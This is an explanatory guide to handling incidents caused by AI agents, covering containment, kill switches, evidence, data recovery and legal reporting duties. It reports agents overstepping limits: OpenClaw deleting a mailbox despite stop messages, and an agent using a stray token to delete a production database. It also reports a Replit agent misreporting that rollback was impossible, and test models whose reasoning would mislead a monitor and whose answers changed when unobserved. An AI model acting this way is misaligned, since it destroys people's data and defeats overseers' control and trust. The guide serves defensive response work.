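3. Stop its sub-agents (the helpers it has started) and any queued work. If the agent has handed 1,000 emails to a mail server, the server will keep sending them after the agent stops.
4. Block further writes to the affected systems, for instance by making a shared folder read-only. This catches anything that the earlier steps missed.
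5. Save the logs. Only then should anybody shut down the agent or the machine it runs on, since a temporary cloud machine may lose its disk when it stops.

Responders pause the agent before revoking its token because a running agent will get an error when the token stops working, and may try to fix it. The PocketOS deletion, for example, began with a credential that didn't work.

Responders will sometimes have to start with the fourth step. If files are disappearing and nobody knows whose agent is responsible, an administrator can still make the folder read-only. The administrator can do the same if an unapproved agent is running on an outside provider's server and the company may be unable to pause it.

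The Coalition for Secure AI recommends containment measures that depend on the type of AI system. For agents, it advises disabling tools, tightening authorisation and checking that the agent has only the permissions it needs. Without tools, an agent can still produce text but cannot act on company systems.

The Coalition also advises making forensic copies before containment. That order makes sense for a chatbot with poisoned training data, where a ten-minute delay probably changes little. But an agent that deletes five files a second would delete 1,500 during five minutes of copying logs. Pausing the agent first stops the deletions without destroying the evidence. For AI systems with memory, the Coalition's advice includes resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Responders should copy an agent's history before doing either, because it may be the only record of why the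 agent deleted the files.

All six of the Coalition's sample playbooks deal with attacks. Its list of incident types includes "Rogue Agentic AI", meaning an agent that takes unexpected actions, but the example given is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". A team that wants a playbook for a mass deletion will have to write its own.

The NCSC's advice deals more directly with running agents. It appeared on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, after several cases of AI systems doing things nobody had sanctioned. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations should also be able to restrict its network access quickly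 and cut its connection to the model.

Cutting off the model ends the agent's loop, because the harness receives no new tool requests. But a script that the agent has already started doesn't need the model and will keep running. Cutting the network stops the script from reaching other systems, but the script can still delete files on its own machine.

The NCSC lists API keys, OAuth grants, authenticated sessions and SSH keys (which give access to servers) among the things a misbehaving agent could affect. Responders can use this list as a checklist for the second step. The advice is interim and mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. An office with one agent in a shared drive needs a way to stop the agent but won't need dedicated hardware.

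### When containment does damage

If an agent uses the same key as the program that sends out invoices, revoking the key stops the invoices too. If the team has already paused the agent, the team has time to give the invoicing program a new key before revoking the old one. If the team can't pause the agent, it has to compare the two harms, and an hour without invoices is usually less damaging than another hour of deletions.

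The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity, which largely avoids this problem for the agent's own credentials. A separate identity doesn't help with a key the agent found in a file. Staff may not remember which programs use that key, so if the agent has stopped, the responder should check the provider's logs for recent use before revoking it.

Killing a process midway can also leave data half changed. For example, an agent might be replacing old client codes with new ones, first in the customer list and then in the invoices. If someone kills it between the two steps, the codes no longer match and the billing program can't match invoices to customers. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which apply a group of changes together or not at all, but only if the agent put both changes in the same transaction. Shared folders rarely have anything similar.

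At DataTalks.Club, an agent deleted the live database while cleaning up duplicates left by a run that had been stopped partway. If the current step is small and harmless, the responder should preferably let the agent finish it and then pause. If the current step is the mass deletion, the responder should kill it at once and deal with the inconsistencies afterwards. In both cases, someone should write down the last step that finished.

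### The OpenClaw mailbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not use her phone to stop an AI agent that was deleting her emails. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. It had worked on a small test mailbox for weeks before Yue connected it to her real one. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

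Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post of 23 February and describes her screenshot of the conversation with the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

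Yue blamed compaction, in which a harness replaces most of a long context with a summary. She wrote that her real mailbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait, so the instruction was no longer in the model's context.

This explains why the agent didn't wait, but it is less clear why a request for suggestions turned into a mass deletion. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files. She wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. The NCSC's August advice on compaction is that organisations should consider repeating critical instructions during long tasks and shouldn't rely on instructions alone. A mailbox token that allowed reading but not deleting would have stopped the agent from deleting email, however many times its instructions were summarised.

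Yue's stop messages probably failed simply because none of them consisted only of a stop phrase. OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a list of these phrases and aborts the run if the whole message matches one. Otherwise, it passes the message to the model as further guidance. In a reply that PC Gamer reproduces, someone told Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked, but she had never sent that word alone.

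Within days, OpenClaw released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases and allowed for exclamation marks (OpenClaw release notes, 2026). The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything". Three of Yue's four messages would now stop the agent. PC Gamer found it a little strange that she hadn't tried "stop" on its own and suggested the story might not be real, but the developers evidently took the problem seriously enough to add her wording.

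The longer list is an improvement, but an employee in a panic may still type something that isn't on it. A stop button would be safer. A successful stop message may also leave parts of the job running:

- Background processes need a separate command, which OpenClaw's documentation tells users to request from the agent itself.
- Sub-agents have their own commands for listing and killing them, according to ClawHub's *Feishu Task Control*.
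- OpenClaw ignores stop commands from people who aren't on its list of permitted senders, AllThings.How explains. A security responder who messages a colleague's agent may therefore get nowhere.

Killing the process, as Yue did, can also fail. Solvea, which sells an AI receptionist, warns that OpenClaw may restart by itself unless someone first turns off its automatic start. Since a September 2026 version, some interrupted tasks also resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), so a responder who reboots the machine to stop a deletion could restart the deletion.

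Yue may have had a quicker option. If OpenClaw was using an OAuth grant to reach her mailbox, she could probably have revoked the grant in her phone's browser. Few people would think of that while watching their email disappear, so responders should practise it beforehand.

### Who may stop an agent?

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a sample table of responsibilities. The incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does the work. In the table, the commander also consults the legal department before taking a model offline. That consultation is sensible if customers depend on the model, but it is far too slow for one employee's agent in a shared drive, where a mistaken pause wastes an hour of somebody's time.

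*Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, an article by the IT services company Acora, recommends that every agent have a named owner with authority to intervene without layers of approval. The NCSC also wants named people or groups to be responsible for what agents do. Most companies can't stop an agent automatically, so somebody has to be available to do it. The owner may be asleep or on a plane, so a duty responder needs the same authority, and the company has to grant it before an incident.

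When OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent, responders pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This is a useful rule for doubtful cases, but 30 minutes is too long during a mass deletion. An agent deleting five files a second would delete another 9,000 in that time. When files are disappearing, an office should pause the agent immediately and investigate afterwards.

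### The dispute over a kill switch

In British politics, "kill switch" has come to mean a much broader power than pausing one agent. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give a minister last-resort power to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure.

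Sobel's amendment could cover an accident, because its wording does not require an attacker. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an emergency exists if the minister reasonably believes that an AI system in a data centre has caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of a relevant system. But the amendment's supporters have national disasters in mind, and no minister would close a data centre because one company had lost some files.

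The government rejected Clement-Jones's amendment, saying that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking access at home would not stop people from building or misusing models elsewhere. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation may run thousands of models, agents and outside services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The executive recommends revoking that agent's credentials and its access to a particular database, and leaving everything else running.

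Some vendors want companies to have a broader way to cut off an agent. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* recommends cutting the physical network connection as soon as monitoring software detects a problem, because an agent may have reached the backups by the time people have reviewed an alert and passed it up the chain. Cutting the connection also saves staff from having to work out which credential the agent is using.

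That advantage matters because selective revocation depends on knowing what to revoke, and many companies have no reliable inventory of their agents. If a company can't identify the agent within a few minutes, disconnecting the whole file store may be the better choice. In a 20-minute disconnection, 500 employees would lose at most about 167 hours of work. That is a lot of lost work to stop an agent stuck in a cheap loop, but it may be worth it if the agent is deleting records that nobody can restore.

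However, the physical switch may not work in an ordinary office. If the agent and the file store are both in the cloud, unplugging the office network disconnects the staff but leaves the agent running.

A company can have both narrow and broad controls. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. For an agent's ordinary mistakes, the evidence supports starting with the narrowest control that is certain to stop the harm. Selective revocation is usually the right choice, but only if the company has already listed its agents and their credentials.

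### A worked timeline

Suppose a sales manager asks a cloud agent to tidy old proposals in a shared folder, then goes into a meeting. The agent mistakes current proposals for old ones. It starts one helper, and the agent and the helper each delete a file every two seconds. The company approved the agent, so the security team can pause it from an administrator's page.

| Time | What happens | Who decides | Files deleted |
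|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The deletions begin | Nobody: the manager is in a meeting | 0 |
| 10:06 | A colleague notices missing proposals and phones the security team | The colleague | 360 |
| 10:09 | The duty responder traces the deletions to the agent and pauses it, along with its weekly job | The duty responder, without further approval | 540 |
| 10:11 | The responder revokes the agent's OAuth grant and looks for other keys it may have found | The duty responder; for a key that other programs share, the incident commander | 600 |
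| 10:13 | Files are still disappearing because the helper has a temporary token; the responder finds the helper and stops it | The duty responder | 660 |
| 10:14 | The responder makes the folder read-only | The duty responder, who tells the head of sales immediately | 660 |
| 10:20 | The commander declares an incident, and an engineer copies the agent's transcript and the file store's logs | The incident commander | 660 |
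| 10:40 | The team pauses two other agents with the same settings | The incident commander, after a call to their owners | 660 |
| 11:30 | The engineer confirms that the copies are readable and shuts down the agent | The incident commander | 660 |

If the responder had made the folder read-only at 10:09, before doing anything to the agent, the company would have lost 540 files instead of 660. The whole sales team would have lost the ability to save its work a few minutes sooner than it did, which is a minor drawback. A responder who can lock the folder with one click should probably do that first, and then follow the usual order.

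The head of sales decides how urgently the team needs the folder back, but the commander decides when it is safe to reopen it. The manager shouldn't restart the agent alone, even with a better instruction, because the commander may still need to know why the agent chose those files.

If the same mistake happened at 2 a.m. and nobody noticed until 8 a.m., the agent and its helper could delete 21,600 files, assuming the folder held that many. The NCSC suggests that organisations might first run autonomous agents during office hours, when people can watch them, and extend the work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

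## How do responders find out what the agent did and restore what was lost?

Before the security team can restore files that an agent deleted or changed, it has to know which files those are.

### The evidence to collect

A responder needs six kinds of evidence:

- Instructions: the employee's requests, the system prompt and any rules files that the harness added.
- Material the agent read, including documents, web pages, error messages and notes from earlier sessions.
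- Tool requests, with their exact details, results and times.
- Credentials: the token or key behind each request, and what it permitted.
- The model and its version, along with the harness's version and settings.
- Logs from the affected systems, such as the file store or cloud provider.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes logs that reveal tampering, says an investigation of a disputed database deletion must establish which tool request ran, which safeguard checked it, and whether a person approved it. Approval can be hard to establish because agents' records often omit approvals or cover them poorly, as they do retries and handovers between agents, according to *Auditable Agents* (2026).

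*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) studied the traces an agent leaves on a computer by running OpenClaw on a virtual machine and comparing copies of the disk before and after each action. The session transcript was the most informative trace. It contained the messages, the tool requests and their results, and any change of model during the session. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript.

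The tested version of OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so a responder who restarts the agent on Monday could erase Friday's logs. It also doesn't store the exact text the model receives at each step, so an investigator has to approximate it from the transcript, the agent's memory files and the markers that show where compaction took place.

The AI provider may briefly keep its own copy of the requests. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but had agreements with some customers to keep nothing, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that privacy settings can leave investigators with little evidence, and advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and logging before an incident.

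### Why the log should name the agent

Suppose a sales manager's agent uses her OAuth token to delete 660 current proposals. The file store's log may show the deletions under her name, as if she had made them by hand. Some logs also record which program used the token, but that doesn't help if the agent worked through her signed-in browser.

This can lead the company to blame the wrong person, and it complicates the repair. If the manager had deliberately deleted 40 outdated proposals that morning, the log would show 700 deletions by one person. Restoring all of them would bring back the 40 she meant to remove, and sorting them by hand would take time.

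If the agent has its own account and credentials, the team can filter the log by the agent's name and restore only the 660 files it affected. The log should still show who the agent was working for, especially if several people share the agent. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record with a "delegation chain", which identifies the agent, its version, and whose authority it acted under.

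A separate identity helps responders trace an agent's actions only while the agent uses it. PocketOS's agent used a token that Crane had created for another job, so its actions would have appeared under that job in a log organised by token. In such cases, responders have to match the times in the agent's transcript with those in the provider's log.

Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and which services were involved, then check what data it accessed, and only then interpret security alerts. For agents, they also check how each one was configured, what data it was authorised to access, and whether it used that authorisation as expected. They can't tell from an access log alone whether an agent acted as expected, since Railway's system correctly treated the PocketOS deletion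 as authorised. TechInformed notes that some activity may still be hard to link to a named user.

### Three kinds of cause

Once responders know what the agent did, they can look for the reasons. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

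| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the system prompt and the harness, which stay the same from task to task | System prompt, harness logs, technical documentation and records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in the particular case | Employee's requests, material the agent read, and the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
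| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out properly | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

Many models produce reasoning text before an answer or a tool request. Together with the record of actions, this text can help responders test all three kinds of cause. "Cognitive" here describes visible faults in an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

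The PocketOS deletion involved all three. Two of the system factors were that the rule the agent later quoted covered only git commands and that the harness sent the deletion request without stopping for approval. According to Cursor's documentation, which Crane quotes, its guardrails can stop commands that might destroy production systems. An investigator would therefore check Cursor's settings and logs to see whether this protection was off, didn't cover the command, or failed.

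The contextual factors are better documented. They include the credential mismatch, the token in an unrelated file, the token's broad permissions and an API that deleted volumes immediately.

The agent probably made three cognitive errors. It didn't check which environment the volume belonged to (observation), apparently assumed the deletion would affect only staging (understanding), and chose to fix a login problem by deleting the volume (decision-making). It made no obvious error in carrying out the action, because the request was valid and deleted the volume it specified.

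The assumption about staging is the least certain of these, because Crane's post doesn't include the agent's reasoning text from before the request. If the agent wrote there that the volume was part of staging, clearer labels might prevent a repeat. If it didn't mention which environment the volume was in, clearer labels might not have helped, and human approval would be the better remedy.

EchoLeak, the only case Ezell and colleagues work through, shows why responders need such records. The flaw let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway.

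### Why the same prompt may not reproduce the failure

Engineers can often find a fault in ordinary software by repeating the input that caused it. But Microsoft warns in its incident response advice that an AI model may produce harmful output one day and something different the next from the same prompt.

One reason is that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. If an early choice leads the agent to open a different file, everything it reads afterwards may be different. The files, the agent's memory or the model may also have changed since the incident.

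A few harmless replays therefore prove little. If an agent would delete the database in 2% of runs from the same starting point, ten replays would have an 82% chance of showing no deletion. The team would need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It should run the replays on a copy of the system, with no live credentials.

Replays can still help to test a suspected cause. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Another model had stopped its attack in the original incident after recognising that its target was real.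 It continued in most of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Microsoft says that a single successful test can't verify a fix to a model's behaviour, and recommends varied tests followed by a period of monitoring. Narrowing the agent's permissions is easier to verify, because the team can send the forbidden request directly and check that the server refuses it.

### Can responders trust the agent's explanation?

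When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the harness sends the model the question and the conversation so far, and the model generates a plausible answer. The model can describe its actions accurately if they are still in the context, but it has no separate record of why it chose them. Ezell and colleagues note that user feedback can train models to be agreeable instead of correct, so an angry user may get only an apology.

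Crane called the PocketOS agent's explanation a confession. It included the statements "I guessed instead of verifying" and "I didn't read Railway's docs". An investigator could check the statement about the docs against the transcript, which should show whether the agent had opened them. The statement about guessing is harder to check. Reasoning text from before the deletion might support it, but asking the agent again would not.

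Replit's agent called its deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", according to Fortune. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Responders should check such claims with the provider or in the restore system.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in its own investigation. It first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, which the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the reasoning text. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, also answered follow-up questions inconsistently. It was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

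The reasoning an agent recorded while acting is better evidence than a later explanation, but it is still incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that the AI provider determines how much of this reasoning appears in the agent's transcript, and that some providers supply only summaries. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled an automated monitor into accepting that the environment was simulated.

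The best check on what the agent did is a record that the agent doesn't control. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a design in which the agent keeps its own account while separate programs record its commands, tool traffic and file changes. Another program then compares the agent's account with those records. A company without such a system can compare the agent's transcript with the file store's log by hand.

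### Restoring databases and documents

Before restoring anything, responders should stop any automatic process that might erase old copies. They should ask the provider for help immediately, because it may have copies that customers can't see, as Railway and AWS did.

A database snapshot is a copy from one moment, so restoring from a nightly snapshot can lose up to a day of work. Point-in-time recovery starts with an older copy and replays the recorded changes up to a chosen second. If an agent deleted a database at 14:32:07, the team could restore it to 14:32:06 and lose almost nothing.

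Restoring an old copy of a database can erase later work. Suppose an agent overwrites 300 prices at 10:00 and nobody notices until 16:00, by which time staff have entered 450 new orders. Restoring the whole database to 09:59 would correct the prices but erase the orders. It is better to restore the old version as a separate copy and transfer only the 300 prices, after checking whether staff have made legitimate changes to any of them since. Staff may still need to correct orders that used the wrong prices.

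Restoring an old backup can also make a database inconsistent with other systems. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, some newer customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. When Railway recovered the missing data on the Monday, PocketOS probably had to combine it with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend.

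Responders can restore deleted documents from the recycle bin and use version history to reverse bad edits. Both usually limit how long they keep files or how many versions they keep, so the team should check these limits on the first day. If the file or version is already gone, the agent's transcript may help. Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw records the contents of files when the agent reads or edits them, which can let investigators recover earlier text. The transcript may therefore contain confidential material, so it needs protection too.

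### Restoring code and recovering money

Responders can often repair committed code more easily, using git's history or a colleague's copy. A "revert" adds a commit that undoes a bad one and leaves later work in place, but the team may have to resolve conflicts if other changes affected the same lines. If the agent erased uncommitted work, the code editor's local history or the agent's transcript may contain some of it.

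Repairing the repository doesn't necessarily repair the live system. If the deployment pipeline has already used the bad code to delete a database, reverting the code may create a new, empty database, so the team still needs a backup of the data.

Money is harder to recover, because the provider has usually supplied what the agent ordered. The company should first shut down any servers and storage the agent rented to stop the charges, then ask for a refund and send logs that show what happened. AWS reduced the DN42 bill by about 71%, but a company shouldn't count on a similar reduction.

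### Why exposure cannot be undone

Nobody can restore the secrecy of a document that the wrong person has read. If an agent puts a salary list in a shared folder, the company can remove the file, but colleagues may already have copied or remembered it. Access logs can show who opened the file, which helps the company limit further spread. Passwords and access keys are a partial exception because the company can replace them so the exposed ones no longer work, though this doesn't undo anything that someone has already done with them.

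### Can an agent respond to its own incidents?

Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. Having the agent repair its own damage can therefore be risky, even if it seems efficient because the agent already has access and a record of what it did. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested a more controlled approach in which people write the response in advance.

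Each AIR rule names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language, and lists steps for containment and recovery. After the agent uses that tool, its model checks whether the incident has occurred. If so, the agent follows the steps, ends its original task, and then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR has it delete the copy, check for others, and add a rule against copying files from system folders into users' folders.

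Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three types of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They measured how many incidents AIR detected, how many it contained and repaired, and how often its new rule prevented a repeat. The totals across their risk categories were:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Repeat prevented |
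|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 in the categories where repair was possible | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

Written recovery steps clearly helped the browser agent repair incidents. Without them, it repaired about 77%. Xiao and colleagues report a 98% repair rate with the steps, but that excludes the three incidents AIR missed. Including them lowers the rate to the 91% in the table.

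The new rules also reduced repeat incidents. When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. However, the tasks were identical in each run, and a company's next incident may differ from its last.

The code agent results are the most relevant to data loss, and they show AIR's main weakness. Xiao and colleagues considered repair inapplicable in 18 of the 25 categories, including those where the agent deletes sensitive files or posts them online. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so it could not have saved the PocketOS database and could at best have blocked a second deletion.

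The test conditions also favoured AIR. The researchers wrote the main set of rules from descriptions of the risks in the test collections, whereas a company would have to anticipate its own risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the code agent fell to about 85%, and some rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The tests used deliberately risky tasks rather than accidents during ordinary office work.

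AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks. The researchers report no false-alarm test for the code agent. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. AIR relies on the agent's own model to judge whether something has gone wrong, so a model that mistakes a live database for a test copy may repeat the mistake when it checks its work.

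## Who has to be told?

Most reporting duties depend on the harm an incident does, so a company may have to report an agent's mistake just as it would a theft of data. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity*, an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that legal security duties for agents in the EU and UK mainly protect users and other outsiders, while a company's security team is used to protecting the company. A company may therefore have to make several reports about an incident it barely notices, even if it need not report one that seriously disrupts its own work.

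### Personal data and the 72-hour rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law, and the UK has kept a very similar version. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An agent can therefore cause a breach by mistakenly wiping customer accounts, corrupting dates of birth or saving a salary list in the wrong folder.

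An accidental deletion by an agent would probably count as a "breach of security" even if the agent used a valid token. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives accidental deletion as an example of a breach of availability.

A company that decides how to use the data has three duties after a breach:

1. It must record every breach, including the effects and the repair, even if it tells nobody else.
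2. It must tell the regulator without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
3. If the risk to people is likely to be high, it must generally tell them too.

Who has to be told depends on the risk to the people in the records, such as fraud, embarrassment or a missed medical appointment, and not on the company's own losses. The report to the regulator describes what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. It doesn't have to identify an attacker.

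The 72 hours include weekends. If a company learns at 7 p.m. on a Friday that its agent has deleted customer records, it has until 7 p.m. on Monday to report it. The EDPB considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a short investigation first. The company can send the details in stages, so it can make the first report before it knows why the agent deleted the records.

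When an agent causes the incident, the 72-hour reporting period may start late. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, warns that harm may last longer before anyone notices it, because people supervise agents less. A company that learns of a deletion after three weeks still has 72 hours to report it, but the regulator may well ask why the company didn't notice sooner.

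The regulator plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). Companies must comply in the meantime. When the regulator asked for evidence on agents in October 2026, its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Legal 500, *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law*, 2026).

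### An encrypted laptop and a deleted customer list

In 2021 the EDPB published guidelines with 18 worked examples of breaches. None involves an AI agent, but five show how the risk test works for stolen devices and missing data. Three concern ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| EDPB example | Record it? | Tell the regulator? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
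| Thieves take two encrypted tablets from a day-care centre, which has backups and sends a command to wipe them | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes an unprotected laptop that holds details of more than 100,000 customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ransomware locks a small manufacturer's data, and a backup restores it within hours | Yes | No | No |
| Ransomware locks an agricultural company's data; it has no electronic backup, and recovery takes five working days | Yes | Yes | No |
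| Ransomware locks a hospital's data; recovery takes two working days, and surgery is cancelled or postponed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Encryption accounts for most of the difference between the first two cases. It made no difference in the other three, where no data had left the organisation and the main question was how long people had to do without it. When an agent deletes data, the incident resembles the ransomware cases in this respect.

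Suppose an agent at an online shop deletes 4,000 customer records. If the shop restores them from a backup within two hours and no order is late, it probably only has to record the breach. If it has to rebuild the records by hand over a week, it should probably tell the regulator. If the same thing happened at a clinic and the records listed patients' allergies, the clinic would probably have to tell the patients as well, because a doctor might prescribe something dangerous in the meantime. Encrypting the database wouldn't make a difference in any of these cases. A good backup limits the harm from a deletion, as encryption does when a laptop is lost.

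Two more of the EDPB's examples show who has to be told when data is exposed. In one, a human insurance agent received a faulty spreadsheet that let him see the details of about two dozen customers who weren't his. He was bound by professional secrecy, reported the mistake at once and confirmed in writing that he had deleted the file. In the EDPB's view, the insurer had to record the breach but didn't have to tell anyone. In the other, a public employment office accidentally emailed jobseekers a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 people. It had to tell both the regulator and the jobseekers.

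An AI agent that sends a contact list to one trustworthy colleague is close to the first case. An agent that shares a salary review with forty people falls somewhere in between. The company would have to consider how sensitive the review was and whether it could rely on all forty to delete their copies.

The duty can pass from one company to another. PocketOS, for example, kept bookings for car rental firms. If those firms had been in Europe, each would probably have been a "controller", which decides how to use the data, and PocketOS a "processor", which handles the data for the controller. A processor has to tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then decides whether to tell the regulator. A firm that heard about the deletion at 9 a.m. on the Saturday would have had until 9 a.m. on the Tuesday to make any report.

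Railway recovered the data on the Monday. The incident would still have been a breach, because people had already come to collect cars and found no booking. But the recovery would have made it much easier for a firm to justify not telling the regulator.

### Companies listed in the United States

A rule adopted in 2023 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose any material "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of their systems or the information in them. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

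That wording could have led to the same argument as "without lawful authority" in the American statutory definition of an incident. The SEC addressed this when it adopted the rule, explaining that an accidental occurrence is unauthorised even if no malicious activity is confirmed. Its example was a company that accidentally exposes customer data, allowing others to access it.

Few agent incidents are likely to be material. Meta, as a listed company, would have had to judge whether its exposure was material, but the exposure lasted about two hours and there was no evidence that anyone had used the access. An overnight bill of $50,000 would not trouble investors in a large company either. They might be concerned if an agent destroyed a retailer's order system in December.

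Unlike the GDPR's deadline, the SEC's four business days start when a company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably. A company under both rules may therefore have to report to a privacy regulator before it knows whether it must tell investors.

### The British clause on AI agents

The UK government wants a legal provision specifically about agents and has put it in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Bill passed its final Commons reading on 16 June 2026 and reached the detailed committee stage in the Lords in September. The Bill had no agent clause at that point.

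On 12 October the minister for AI told Parliament that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and how to learn from AI incidents. It was also planning how the state should respond when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, gives a reason for the extra work: an incident with agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are used to.

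The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October, and MPs debated the Bill again in November. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as upcoming, so the clause was apparently not yet law.

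Miller describes the clause as a power to collect information about incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Later regulations will set out the important definitions, and the government plans to consult industry. Until then, it is hard to know which incidents qualify. For example, it would be unclear whether the PocketOS deletion qualified if it had happened at a water company. The agent used a token it was never meant to have, which sounds like a loss of control. But the token was valid and the agent was still working on its task, so a lawyer could argue that nobody had lost control and the company had given the agent too much access.

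The clause won't apply directly to most offices. The Bill covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Westminster Brief reports that it also covers data centres above a certain size, companies that manage large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances, and large and medium-sized providers of outsourced IT services. The Bill doesn't cover a marketing agency whose agent deletes its client files, but it may cover the IT company that runs the agency's systems.

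The Bill will also require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro. "Attacks" is probably too narrow, because the 2018 regulations that the Bill amends define an incident as an event with an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems, without mentioning an attacker. If an agent accidentally shut down a hospital's booking system, the incident could therefore be reportable under the general rules, whatever the new clause ends up covering.

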